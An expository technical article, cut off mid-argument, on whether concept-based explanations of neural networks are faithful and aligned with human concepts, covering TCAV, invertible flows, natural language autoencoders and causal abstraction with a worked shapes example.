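# Faithfulness of concept-based explanations and the supervision needed to recover human concepts

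## What is a concept-based explanation, and when is it faithful?

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's output in terms of properties that a person can recognise and name, such as "red", "square" or "striped". It belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that develops methods for finding out why a machine-learning model produced a given output. These methods are needed because networks learn from examples, and nobody decides in advance what their internal numbers should stand for. A trained network whose inner workings were not designed for people to read is called a black box. At any chosen layer, the network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers called its representation (M), and the later layers compute the output from M.

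The person who wants the explanation has a vocabulary, H, of ℓ human concepts. A concept-based explainer extracts a set of concepts, Ĥ, from M, shows the person their values and states how each one contributes to the output. The explanation is unfaithful if it misreports what the network computes, and misaligned if its words don't mean what the reader takes them to mean. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) argued that a map from M to Ĥ that loses no information does much to make the explanation faithful. It added that learning such a map with the right meanings may take an enormous number of labelled examples, unless the network's representation already matches the user's concepts.

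### From heat maps to concepts

The more familiar explanation of an image classifier is a heat map, or saliency map, which scores every pixel for its influence on the output. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a black box that tags a photograph of a red sports car as "positive". The heat map highlights the car's pixels, but it would look the same whether the network responds to anything red, to any car or only to sports cars. The map therefore doesn't let someone predict the output for a red bicycle or a blue van. A sharper map would not help, because the color, the car and its sportiness all occupy the same part of the picture. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, describe this as a gap between the "where" and the "what".

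People can misread heat maps even when location should be enough to answer the question. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was correct. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to work out whether each relied more on the object or the caption. Fifty online workers studied heat maps and rated the importance of both. The workers correctly identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. This was a small test of two heat-map methods of the time, so it is weak evidence about later ones. The red car is a harder case, because even a careful reader could not get the answer from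 the map.

### How an explainer works

An explainer first chooses a layer, since M differs from layer to layer. The choice affects how accurately some concepts can be read. In the network they examined, Kim and colleagues could read simple concepts such as colours accurately at every layer, but their accuracy for objects and other abstract concepts rose towards the later layers.

Next, the explainer needs a direction in the space of M for each concept. The standard way to get one from labelled examples is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced. For "striped", the analyst collects pictures of striped things and a batch of random pictures, runs both through the network and records M for each picture. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups with a flat boundary. The concept's direction, v, is the vector perpendicular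 to that boundary. Any set of pictures yields some vector, meaningful or not, so the analyst repeats the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and discards a concept if its results are inconsistent.

The other way needs no labels. The analyst records M for many images, stacks the records into a matrix A, and looks for a factorisation A ≈ UVᵀ, in which V holds a small number of directions and U holds the amount of each direction in each image. Fel and colleagues showed that the known methods of this type solve the same problem under different constraints:

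- k-means clustering assigns each image to exactly one direction. A red square therefore lands in one cluster and cannot count as both "red" and "square".
- Principal component analysis keeps the directions at right angles to each other. It reconstructs M best, but it can overlook a concept that every image shares, such as the dog's head in a set of dog pictures, because such a concept adds nothing to the variation.
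- Non-negative matrix factorisation forbids negative numbers, which favours directions that behave like parts of a whole.
- A sparse autoencoder uses a small network to compute the amounts and allows only a few of them to differ from zero in any one image.

*FaCT* (2025) notes that sparse autoencoders have become popular for both language and vision models. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) finds that unsupervised methods differ only in their constraints, and it uses the same geometry to describe networks with a built-in, supervised concept layer.

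With directions in hand, the explainer computes the concept values, Ĥ, for a given input. In the simplest case it multiplies M by each direction and adds up the products. It then has to state what each concept contributed to the output. TCAV does this by asking how the score of a class, h, would change if M moved a tiny step along the concept's direction:

S = ∇h(M) · v

A positive S means that more of the concept raises the class score. The TCAV score for "striped" and "zebra" is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. Other explainers give each concept value a weight and present these value-weight pairs as the explanation.

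An analyst who starts with labelled examples, such as pictures of stripes, knows what the resulting direction is supposed to mean but must still show that the network uses it. Decomposing M requires no labels and yields directions taken from the network itself, but someone must then look at the images in which each direction is strongest and find a name for it, if one exists.

A concept-based model is trained from the start to compute concepts first and predict from them, whereas an explainer is applied to an existing network and leaves it unchanged.

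### Three networks that agree on every image

A toy example illustrates the two conditions. Each image shows a single shape, and the user has three yes-or-no concepts: red, square and large. A network outputs "yes" when the shape is red and square, whatever its size, and "no" otherwise. M consists of just three bits, which training could have arranged in many ways, including the following.

In the reordered code, M = (large, not red, square), which is the user's concepts in another order with one inverted. In the XOR code, M = (red XOR square, square, large), where XOR ("exclusive or") equals 1 when exactly one of the two properties holds. The reshuffled code arbitrarily assigns one of the eight bit patterns to each of the eight possible shapes.

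| Red | Square | Large | Output | Reordered code | XOR code | Reshuffled code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | 010 | 000 | 001 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | no | 110 | 001 | 101 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no | 011 | 110 | 010 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no | 000 | 100 | 110 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no | 100 | 101 | 000 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | 001 | 010 | 011 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | 101 | 011 | 100 |

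Each pattern belongs to exactly one kind of shape, so no code loses information. The later layers only need a different rule for each code. The output is "yes" when the second bit is 0 and the third is 1 in the reordered code, when the first bit is 0 and the second is 1 in the XOR code, and when the pattern is 011 or 100 in the reshuffled code. The three networks give identical outputs, but they differ a good deal in how hard they are to explain. A linear classifier of the TCAV type can detect "red" from the reordered code without error, but no flat boundary separates the red shapes from the others in the XOR code or the reshuffled one.

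### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation matches what the network computes. For a concept-based explanation, this covers both the link between M and Ĥ and how the explanation uses Ĥ. Marconato and colleagues treat faithfulness as a property of the map between M and Ĥ. *FACE* (2025), which proposes an extraction method, emphasizes use and defines an explanation as faithful if the concepts it highlights are the ones the model's predictions depend on. Both parts are necessary, because an explainer can read a concept correctly from M and then assign it a role in the output that the concept does not have.

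Plausibility is no substitute for faithfulness. United States law requires a lender who turns down an applicant to give the principal reasons. Under the official commentary, those reasons must describe the factors the lender actually scored, so the lender can't cite a reasonable-sounding factor that the model ignored.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the general definition leaves room for measures that disagree. They rewrote eight published measures of faithfulness in one mathematical form and found that the measures differ in what they take an explanation to claim, which altered inputs they use to test the claim, and how they combine the results. They also proved that some measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In the shapes example, suppose that an explainer accounts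 for the "yes" on a red square with the single word "red". This explanation is true if it claims that the output depends on redness, since a square of another colour gets a "no", but false if it claims that redness is enough for a "yes", since a red circle also gets a "no".

Shanklin and colleagues studied explanations that score or select input features, and they limit their conclusion to those. A list of concepts seems to have the same gap, because the list alone doesn't determine what is being claimed. So a verdict of "faithful" is incomplete until someone specifies the claim, however faithfulness is measured.

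### Alignment and name transfer

Alignment is a match in meaning between H and Ĥ. Marconato and colleagues derive it from a test they call name transfer. Suppose a user has a knob for each human concept and a display of the extracted concepts. The user turns only the "red" knob and watches what changes. If one reading changes in a way the user can follow, the user can name that reading "red".

Formally, each extracted concept Ĥⱼ must have the form

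Ĥⱼ = μⱼ(Hᵢ, Nⱼ)

where Hᵢ is a single human concept, Nⱼ is independent noise and μⱼ is the function that connects them. Every human concept needs at least one extracted concept that follows it; several may follow the same one. Two conditions then apply.

- No mixing: as long as Hᵢ stays fixed, Ĥⱼ does not change, even when somebody forcibly changes the other human concepts.
- Monotonicity: as Hᵢ increases, the average of Ĥⱼ over the noise either always rises or always falls.

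The word "forcibly" matters because properties can be correlated. If every red shape in a collection happens to be large, a bit that tracks size looks exactly like a bit that tracks redness. The only way to tell them apart is an intervention, which changes one property while holding the other fixed.

Suppose a user turns the knobs on the three codes, treating each bit as an extracted concept. In the reordered code, the "red" knob changes only the second bit, always from 1 to 0 when red is switched on. Each of the other two knobs also changes a single bit in a consistent direction, so the user can name all the bits within minutes. In the XOR code, the "red" knob changes only the first bit, but the "square" knob changes both the first and second bits. Switching red on also raises the first bit for a circle and lowers it for a square. The first bit therefore follows neither concept, and the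 user's vocabulary has no name for it, although it has names for the second and third bits. In the reshuffled code, name transfer fails completely. Switching red on flips all three bits for a small circle but only the last bit for a small square.

Disentanglement is an older requirement that resembles alignment, and researchers often treat it as a sign of interpretability. A representation is disentangled with respect to a set of concepts when each of its elements carries information about at most one of them. Marconato and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the no-mixing condition, so it allows any relation between a concept and its element, whereas alignment requires a monotonic one. This difference doesn't appear with yes-or-no concepts such as "large", because a noiseless bit that responds to one such concept can only copy it or invert it. It does appear when the concept is a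 size from 1 to 5. An element of M that takes the values 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 as the size increases carries information about size alone, so it is perfectly disentangled, but a user who turned the size knob would see the value jump about and could not say what a higher value meant.

It does not rule out inversion, and definitions have begun to differ on this point. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) requires the model's concept to move in the same direction as the user's. If the user judges one apple larger than another, the model's "size" must be higher for it too. On that definition, the bit for "not red" does not count as "red" until somebody flips it. An inverted concept can still be part of an otherwise sound system. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives an example in which "Latin" concepts mean the opposite of their "English" counterparts,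 but the translation is consistent throughout. The remedy there is to compare the two vocabularies and swap the labels. This is easy for a yes-or-no concept, but noticing that a swap is needed takes at least one labelled example.

The knob test also assumes that the user's concepts can change independently, but often they cannot. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, and a person who knows this would not accept a "temperature" reading that changed while the "colour" reading stayed the same. For such cases, Marconato and colleagues group concepts into blocks and forbid mixing only between blocks, so a position given as an angle and a distance may still correspond to a user's horizontal and vertical coordinates. They require a translation within each block that the user can follow mentally, and concede that this depends on the person and is hard to define.

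An explanation can be useful without perfect alignment between the model's concepts and human ones. People understand each other even when they use the same words slightly differently, and a concept that never appears in an explanation doesn't need to match a human concept. But if a value labeled "red" also carries information about another property, the label misleads readers who rely on it. This fault is called concept leakage.

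### Why neither property implies the other

Marconato and colleagues describe alignment as independent of faithfulness, because alignment is a property of the map from H to Ĥ and faithfulness is a property of the map between M and Ĥ. The shapes example includes a case of alignment without faithfulness and a case of faithfulness without alignment.

Suppose an explainer exactly copies the three bits of the network with the XOR code and displays them under the names "red", "square" and "large". The copy loses nothing, and the reported rule (first bit off, second bit on) is the rule that the later layers apply. But when the input is a red square, the user reads "yes, because the shape is square and not red". Anyone who believed this would expect a "yes" for blue squares and a "no" for red ones, and would be wrong both times. The explanation is therefore faithful but misaligned. Attaching the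 same three names to the reordered code would also mislead the user, but swapping the names and inverting one of them would fix the problem. No such change would fix the explanation of the XOR code, because its first bit does not stand for any of the user's concepts.

The opposite case is an explanation that is aligned but unfaithful. With the reordered code, a classifier trained to detect "large" from M will be perfect, because the first bit records whether the shape is large. The explanation might then be "yes, because the shape is large". The word means what the user thinks it means, and the detector is right about every image. But the output does not depend on size. A large circle gets a "no" and a small red square gets a "yes".

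This second mistake is easy to make by accident, since the most natural thing to check is a detector's accuracy on labelled images. High accuracy establishes that M contains information about a concept, but not that the later layers use that information, which is why TCAV also computes how the output responds to the concept's direction. Barbiero and colleagues make a similar distinction. One premise of their theory is that model and user agree on the meaning of each concept, and another is that the output depends only on those concepts.

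### Whose concepts?

H is always a particular person's vocabulary. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a medical diagnosis in which "intraepithelial" may be essential to a physician but mean nothing to the patient. A colour-blind observer may be unable to tell apart wavelengths that shaped the image, so "red" covers something different for that observer than for most people. Labels from a public dataset can cause a subtler problem, because they record what the annotators meant by a word, and a given user may mean something else by it.

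If the physician and the patient ask about the same diagnosis, the black box uses the same list of numbers M and the same computation from M to the output. H differs between them, so an explainer has to learn a different map for each. An explainer fitted to the physician's labels may be perfectly aligned for the physician and still need a new set of labels before the patient can use it.

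## What does an invertible map between representation and concepts guarantee?

The physician's explainer and the patient's explainer translate the same M into different words. Either translation can be invertible, meaning that someone could compute M from the translated values alone. Marconato and colleagues call invertibility "a solid basis for faithfulness" because it lets an analyst restate any claim in the explanation about Ĥ as a claim about M, and restate any relation between M and the prediction in terms of Ĥ.

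Write g for the network's later layers, so that the output is g(M), and T for the explainer's map, so that Ĥ = T(M). If T has an inverse, T⁻¹, then

output = g(M) = g(T⁻¹(Ĥ))

The right-hand side is a rule based only on concepts, and it matches the network on every input. If T instead maps two representations to the same Ĥ but the later layers produce different outputs for them, no rule based only on Ĥ can match the network on both inputs.

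### The argument on the XOR code

In the XOR code, M = (m₁, m₂, m₃) = (red XOR square, square, large), and the network outputs "yes" when m₁ = 0 and m₂ = 1. The following map turns M into the user's concepts:

ĥ₁ = m₁ XOR m₂, ĥ₂ = m₂, ĥ₃ = m₃

Here ĥ₁ is "red", because a second XOR with "square" cancels the first. The inverse is m₁ = ĥ₁ XOR ĥ₂, with the other two bits copied back. Substituting this inverse into the network's rule translates the rule into concepts. The condition m₁ = 0 becomes "ĥ₁ and ĥ₂ are equal", and m₂ = 1 becomes ĥ₂ = 1. Both hold only when ĥ₁ and ĥ₂ are both 1, so the translated rule is "yes if the shape is red and square". It is correct for all eight shapes. Size does not appear in it, and no one had to decide that size is irrelevant.

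In the other direction, an explanation that mentions "red" refers to ĥ₁ = 1, which means that exactly one of the network's first two bits is on. An engineer can check this inside the network.

Marconato and colleagues concede in a footnote that a restated explanation may no longer be simple or understandable, although it still contains all the information. In the reshuffled code, for example, "red" becomes "the last bit is off, except when the first two bits are 0 and 1, when it is on". A rule that is simple in M can also become complicated when translated into concepts, and this matters more to the user. If the XOR network's output were m₁, its rule would involve only one bit of M, but the user would read "red or square, but not both".

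In a real network, g(T⁻¹(Ĥ)) is the inverse map followed by all the black box's later layers, so the exact rule for getting from concepts to the output is itself a large neural network. Replacing that rule with a short list of weighted concepts requires separate evidence that the list is accurate.

### Where the guarantee runs out

An invertible map between M and Ĥ does not guarantee that the user can understand Ĥ, because invertibility does not depend on the user's vocabulary. For example, the identity map, Ĥ = M, is invertible but explains nothing, since the user gets back the same list of numbers that needed explaining. A flexible enough invertible map can also match a network to almost any algorithm, including one the network does not run.

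The number of concepts also limits what an invertible map can guarantee. Suppose M has 768 numbers and the user has 20 concepts, each measured by one number. Unless the activations happen to lie on a surface of 20 dimensions or fewer, no continuous map can compress M into 20 numbers and recover it afterwards. An invertible map must therefore output another 748 numbers, called the residual, which hold the part of M that the named concepts do not cover. The residual keeps the map lossless, but the prediction may depend on it. If the user of the shapes network knows only "red" and "large", the map can output those two and a residual bit, r, that records whether the shape is square. The exact rule is then "yes if the shape is red and r is 1". Half of the red shapes get a "yes" and half a "no", and the user cannot tell which from the named concepts.

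The residual can also make changes to a concept misleading, even when the explainer reads that concept correctly. The map would still be invertible if r were m₁, that is, red XOR square. In a collection where all eight shapes are equally common, this r is statistically independent of both "red" and "large", so it seems to contain only what those concepts leave out. Now take a large blue square, for which M is 111, "red" is 0 and r is 1. An analyst who wants to know whether colour matters switches "red" to 1, holds r at 1 and maps back to M = 101, which is a large red circle. The output stays at "no", and the analyst concludes that colour made no difference, although a large red square would have received a "yes". The map is invertible and its "red" is correct for every image, but changing "red" with r fixed also changed the shape. Marconato and colleagues expect a black box to mix factors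 that the user can interpret with factors that the user cannot, so this problem could also arise outside the toy example.

Yes-or-no concepts also rule out an invertible map when the representation is continuous. Twenty of them allow 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million, and continuous activations can take far more values than that. Many representations must therefore share a combination, so the concepts don't determine which one the network had. The shapes networks avoid this only because their M is binary as well. An explainer that computes a graded score for "red" can lose the same information later, when it shows the user "red: yes" instead of 0.83.

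### Invertible by construction

Training an ordinary neural network to map M to Ĥ does not ensure that the map has an inverse, because a layer may send two different inputs to the same output. A normalizing flow always has an inverse because it is a chain of adjustable steps that each have an exact inverse. People usually train it to turn a complicated distribution of data into a simple bell curve. *Generative Modeling* (2025), a review, traces the framework to work by Dinh and colleagues and lists the affine coupling layer among its common building blocks.

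A coupling layer splits its input into two halves, a and b, and uses each half to rescale and shift the other:

a′ = a · s₁(b) + t₁(b)

b′ = b · s₂(a′) + t₂(a′)

The functions s and t are small neural networks. To invert the layer, undo the steps in reverse order:

b = (b′ − t₂(a′)) / s₂(a′)

a = (a′ − t₁(b)) / s₁(b)

This works because each step leaves one half unchanged, so the inverse can use that half to recompute the same s and t. The functions s and t need not be invertible, but s must never be zero. *Learning Disentangled Semantic Spaces of Explanations via Invertible Neural Networks* (2023), which applies such layers to sentence representations, ensures this by computing the logarithm of s and then exponentiating it, which always gives a positive value.

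For example, let a = 1 and b = 2, and use s(x) = 1 + x² and t(x) = −|x| in both steps.

| Direction | Scale and shift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, from b = 2 | s = 5, t = −2 | a′ = 1 · 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Forward, from a′ = 3 | s = 10, t = −3 | b′ = 2 · 10 − 3 = 17 |
| Back, from a′ = 3 | s = 10, t = −3 | b = (17 + 3) / 10 = 2 |
| Back, from b = 2 | s = 5, t = −2 | a = (3 + 2) / 5 = 1 |

Neither s nor t is invertible here, since each gives the same value for 2 and −2, but the layer's input can still be recovered exactly. This holds for any t and any s that is never zero, including the random settings from which training begins, so a chain of these layers is invertible before it has processed any images.

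### The invertible interpretation network

Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, turned this construction into a concept-based explainer by attaching a flow to a trained network, which they left unchanged. Their flow alternates coupling layers with simple rescaling and with fixed random shuffles, which ensure that the next coupling layer combines different numbers. It has 12 such blocks when M has 64 or 256 numbers, and six when M has 2,048.

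The output has the same length as M, and Esser and colleagues divide it into groups of numbers called factors, one for each named concept and one for the residual. The size of a concept's factor depends on how strongly the entries of M correlate between images that share the concept. For a network that recognises coloured handwritten digits from an M of 64 numbers, the method assigned 22 numbers to the digit and 11 to the colour, leaving 31 for the residual. For an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, it assigned 12 to the digit and 19 to the colour, leaving 33. The colour factor is smaller in the digit recogniser because recognising digits depends less on colour. In both cases, about half the numbers were not assigned to a named concept.

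To give the factors their meanings, Esser and colleagues train the flow on pairs of images that share a concept, such as two animals of the same species. Call the two representations Mᵃ and Mᵇ. For the shared concept F, the training loss contains the term

‖T(Mᵇ)_F − σ · T(Mᵃ)_F‖² / (1 − σ²), with σ = 0.9

which is small when the two images have similar values in factor F. Other terms pull the remaining factors towards independent bell curves. The flow could make all of these terms small by shrinking every representation almost to zero, so the loss also contains −log |det T′|, which penalises shrinking. The determinant measures how much T enlarges a small region. In the numerical example it is 5 · 10 = 50.

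The pairs are a form of human supervision, and Esser and colleagues looked for ways to reduce the effort they require. In one version, the user draws just two sketches, for instance one with round strokes and one with angular ones, and a style-transfer program redraws the training images in both styles. Another version uses no pairs, so the flow learns to turn M into independent components and the user looks for their meanings afterwards.

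They tested the method by changing one factor, mapping the result back to M and running the rest of the network. In an autoencoder trained on animal faces, they combined the species factor of one picture with the residual of another. The decoded image showed the first animal's species with the second animal's direction of gaze. Similar swaps worked on pictures of clothed people and on coloured digits. In the digit recogniser, which was about 97% accurate, random changes to the colour factor had almost no effect on the predictions, but changes to the digit factor had a large effect. The predictions of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on the animal faces, often changed when they altered the roundness of contours, but did not respond to greyscale.

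These experiments show that the inverse is useful for studying what a network responds to. They are limited evidence of alignment because they rely mainly on example images and plots, and the supervised experiments cover only one or two named concepts at a time. Esser and colleagues also show a failure on photographs of celebrities. They trained the flow without pairs, then found a direction for "beard" by comparing faces with and without one. Although the map was exactly invertible, adding a beard also changed the person's apparent gender in three of the four examples shown, because beards and gender are strongly correlated in the data.

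Training on pairs would not necessarily reveal the misleading residual in the shapes example either. If the two shapes in each pair match in redness and differ at random in everything else, their values of r are unrelated whether r records "square" or "red XOR square", so the loss gives no basis for choosing between the two.

Recent work still uses flows, often for narrower purposes. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes how to add a flow to a frozen sentence autoencoder so that a user can edit the transformed representation and map it back. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) gives every concept its own flow, usually of eight coupling layers, and uses it to generate the representation the concept would have if its label were different. Each concept's flow covers only that concept's representation, so the flows' invertibility doesn't imply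 that the concepts together preserve all of M.

A map from M also cannot restore information that earlier layers have discarded. If a network removes colour before the chosen layer, an invertible map will preserve a representation without colour. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) addresses a related problem, using invertible networks to recover the variations in an input that a representation ignores.

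### Inverses that are only approximate

"Invertible" sometimes has a looser meaning. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) builds its explainer on non-negative matrix factorisation. The inverse adds the concept directions back together, which recovers the activations only approximately.

The approximation can leave out information that the later layers use. Suppose the concept directions are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The representation (2, 1, 3) is exactly two parts of the first direction plus one part of the second. No combination gives (3, 2, 2) exactly, and the closest is again two parts of the first plus one part of the second. Both representations therefore receive the same concept values, and the inverse returns (2, 1, 3) for both. If the output of the later layers depends on whether the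 first number is larger than the last, it differs between the two representations, and no explanation in terms of these concepts can account for the difference.

The inverse is still useful here because it makes the loss measurable. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) describes this as a feature of the method, which replaced an earlier explainer's k-means clustering with matrix factorisation. Zhang and colleagues compared several factorisations and found that non-negative factorisation was best for both fidelity and interpretability, in computational tests and in experiments with people. Fidelity therefore has to be measured for each network, whereas a flow would lose nothing.

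### Round trips through text

A newer family of systems translates M into ordinary language and back. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic trained two copies of a language model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives M from a single layer at a single position in a text and describes it in less than about 500 word-pieces. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and estimates M. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared difference between M and the estimate.

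The procedure requires no human labels. Starting from plain copies made training unstable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries of the input texts written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. That start, together with a penalty on drifting away from it, keeps the descriptions in readable English. They measure the round trip by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

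A fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 1 means exact recovery, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than predicting the mean. The FVE was around 0.3 to 0.4 after the preparatory stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 after full training on three of Anthropic's Claude models. The reconstruction therefore still lacked 20% to 40% of the variance, and this design has no residual to carry it. If the later layers use the missing part, the reconstruction cannot reproduce its effect.

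Even an imperfect inverse can be used for experiments. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the description of its activation mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit-related words to mouse-related ones, reconstructed an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model's rhyme changed accordingly about half the time. This is good evidence that the description contained something relevant to the rhyme, but the failures suggest it may also have missed a lot.

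A high FVE does not guarantee that the descriptions are true, because nothing in the training objective requires them to be. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation. If a verbalizer wrote "blue circle" for every red square and "red square" for every blue circle, reconstruction could still be perfect, as long as the reconstructor had learned the same mapping. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a less clear-cut case, in which reconstruction depends on the wording of a claim whose content is false. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev, who independently developed a similar system, found that the descriptions were nearly always enough to pick out the right activation among 1,000 candidates. Simple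 linear classifiers were still better than the descriptions at classifying the same activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code in the descriptions. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor appears to rely mostly on the ordinary content of the text. This makes an extreme case like the swapped shapes unlikely in their systems. But the descriptions still made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved. On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

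*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a sharper split between reconstruction and usefulness in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Early in training, the descriptions became better at revealing a text's historical period and the method behind a mathematical answer. With further training, they became worse at both, although reconstruction kept improving.

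The learned inverse also has to be tested again whenever the model changes. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that the inverse transfers to lightly retrained versions of a model with little loss of explained variance. A flow's inverse needs no such test because it holds for any list of numbers, although the meanings of the flow's factors could still shift.

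### What the labels pay for

A chain of coupling layers is invertible without any labelled examples, and Marconato and colleagues themselves cite the network of Esser and colleagues as one that guarantees a one-to-one relation. Marconato and colleagues' claim that making the map invertible may require an enormous number of labelled examples is therefore too strong as a general claim. It is a fair warning about an explainer that learns an unrestricted map from labels alone, because nothing prevents such a map from merging two patterns that the labels did not cover.

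Their illustration assumes that an invertible relation between M and the human concepts already exists, and uses the labelled examples for alignment, which means finding out which pattern of M corresponds to which combination of concepts. With three bits there are 8! = 40,320 one-to-one maps from M to Ĥ, all lossless. Only 48 pass the knob test, since the user's three concepts can appear in six orders and each may or may not be inverted. Only one of those 48 gives every concept its correct name without inversion. An engineer can pick one of the 40,320 maps without asking the user anything, but narrowing them down to the 48 requires information about the user's concepts, and the amount required can grow exponentially with the number of concepts.

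*Learning Disentangled Semantic Spaces of Explanations via Invertible Neural Networks* trained the same kind of invertible network on sentences with and without supervision about their content. Both versions were invertible by design, but classifiers could tell groups of sentences apart more accurately from the supervised version than from the unsupervised one or the original representation. Supervision improved how the concepts were arranged but wasn't needed for invertibility.

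Text descriptions similarly needed supervision beyond reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase of training in which a language model judged the claims in each description, rewarding true ones and penalising false ones. This made the claims substantially more accurate, which reconstruction alone had not done. Although the judgments came from a model, they were still a separate source of information about what the words should mean. The phase had to be short because descriptions became vague and hedged when the same supervision ran throughout training.

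An engineer can use unlabelled data to test whether a learned map loses information, by training a second network to recover M from Ĥ and measuring its error, but no similar test using only M and Ĥ can show that "red" means red to the user.

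## Can an invertible map find concepts that the network does not use?

Labels can establish that "red" means red to the user, and an invertible map preserves all the information in M, but neither shows that the later layers use redness. To test for use, researchers change the part of the representation that supposedly holds a concept and check whether the output changes as it should. This is stricter than measuring the accuracy of a probe, a small model trained to read a concept from M. But the map determines which part of the representation to change, and a powerful enough invertible map can pass the test with concepts that the network never computes.

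### Causal abstraction

The theory behind the test is called causal abstraction. An algorithm, in this theory, is a series of steps with named intermediate variables, such as "work out whether the shape is red, work out whether it is square, and answer 'yes' if both are true". A network implements the algorithm if changing one of these variables has the same effect as changing the matching part of the representation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express this as an equation. With N for the network and A for the algorithm, it is

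τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(A_ω(i))

Here i is a change to the network, ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's internal state into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm must therefore match the network both when nothing is changed and when these changes are made.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small hand-built network that compares two pairs of inputs. For the first pair, it computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), which are both zero only when x₁ = x₂. The variable "the first pair matches" therefore corresponds to these two hidden numbers. Setting both to zero makes the network continue as if the pair had matched.

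Agreement under such changes is not enough to locate a variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) points out that, to find where the network represents a concept, an analyst must also assign each variable a separate block of the representation.

### Distributed alignment search

A concept often has no neuron of its own. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger introduced with other co-authors, therefore passes M through an invertible map, φ, before looking for the concept. "Alignment" here means matching variables with parts of the representation, not agreeing with the user on what a word means.

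The XOR code makes a convenient example, since the previous section already gave an invertible map from its three bits to "red", "square" and "large". The analyst picks a base input, here a small blue square, and a source input, a large red circle. To test "red", the analyst then takes five steps:

1. Run the network on both inputs and record M, which is 110 for the base and 101 for the source.
2. Apply φ, which gives (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The first entry stands for "red".
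3. Replace the base's first entry with the source's, giving (1, 1, 0).
4. Apply φ⁻¹, which turns this into M = 010.
5. Run the later layers on the new M. The output is "yes".

The algorithm gives the same output, because a blue square with "red" switched on counts as a red square. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output equals the algorithm's. It is 100% for the XOR code over all 64 combinations of base and source. Treating the first bit of M as "red", without using the map, would give 75%. A network that always outputs "no" would score the same, because the algorithm outputs "no" after three-quarters of the swaps.

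In a real network, the analyst doesn't know φ in advance and has to train it. The analyst chooses how many numbers each variable may occupy, freezes the network's weights, and trains φ until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. The analyst then measures accuracy on new swaps. Because the training targets come from the algorithm, training favors a φ that makes the network behave like the algorithm, whether or not the network ever does so without swaps.

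### Any algorithm, any network

Philosophers faced a similar problem with an early definition of computation, which held that a physical system runs a computation if some mapping carries the system's states onto the computation's states in the right order. Because the mapping could be chosen freely, almost any system seemed to run almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues recount that these "triviality arguments" convinced many that the definition needed to be stricter. Requiring the system to respond correctly to changes was supposed to help.

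Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem returns if φ can be any invertible map. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same representation.
- At every layer, each possible output has some representation that produces it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
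- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any network that solves the task counts as implementing any algorithm that solves it. The swaps may use only values that some input would produce, a restriction analysts also use in practice.

The proof builds φ as a lookup table, which the eight shapes can illustrate. Suppose M consists of two real numbers, and each shape gives a different pair. A roundabout algorithm first computes v, which is 1 if exactly one of "red" and "large" is true. It then works out redness from v and size, and answers "yes" if the shape is red and square. The algorithm always answers correctly, but suppose the network never computes v.

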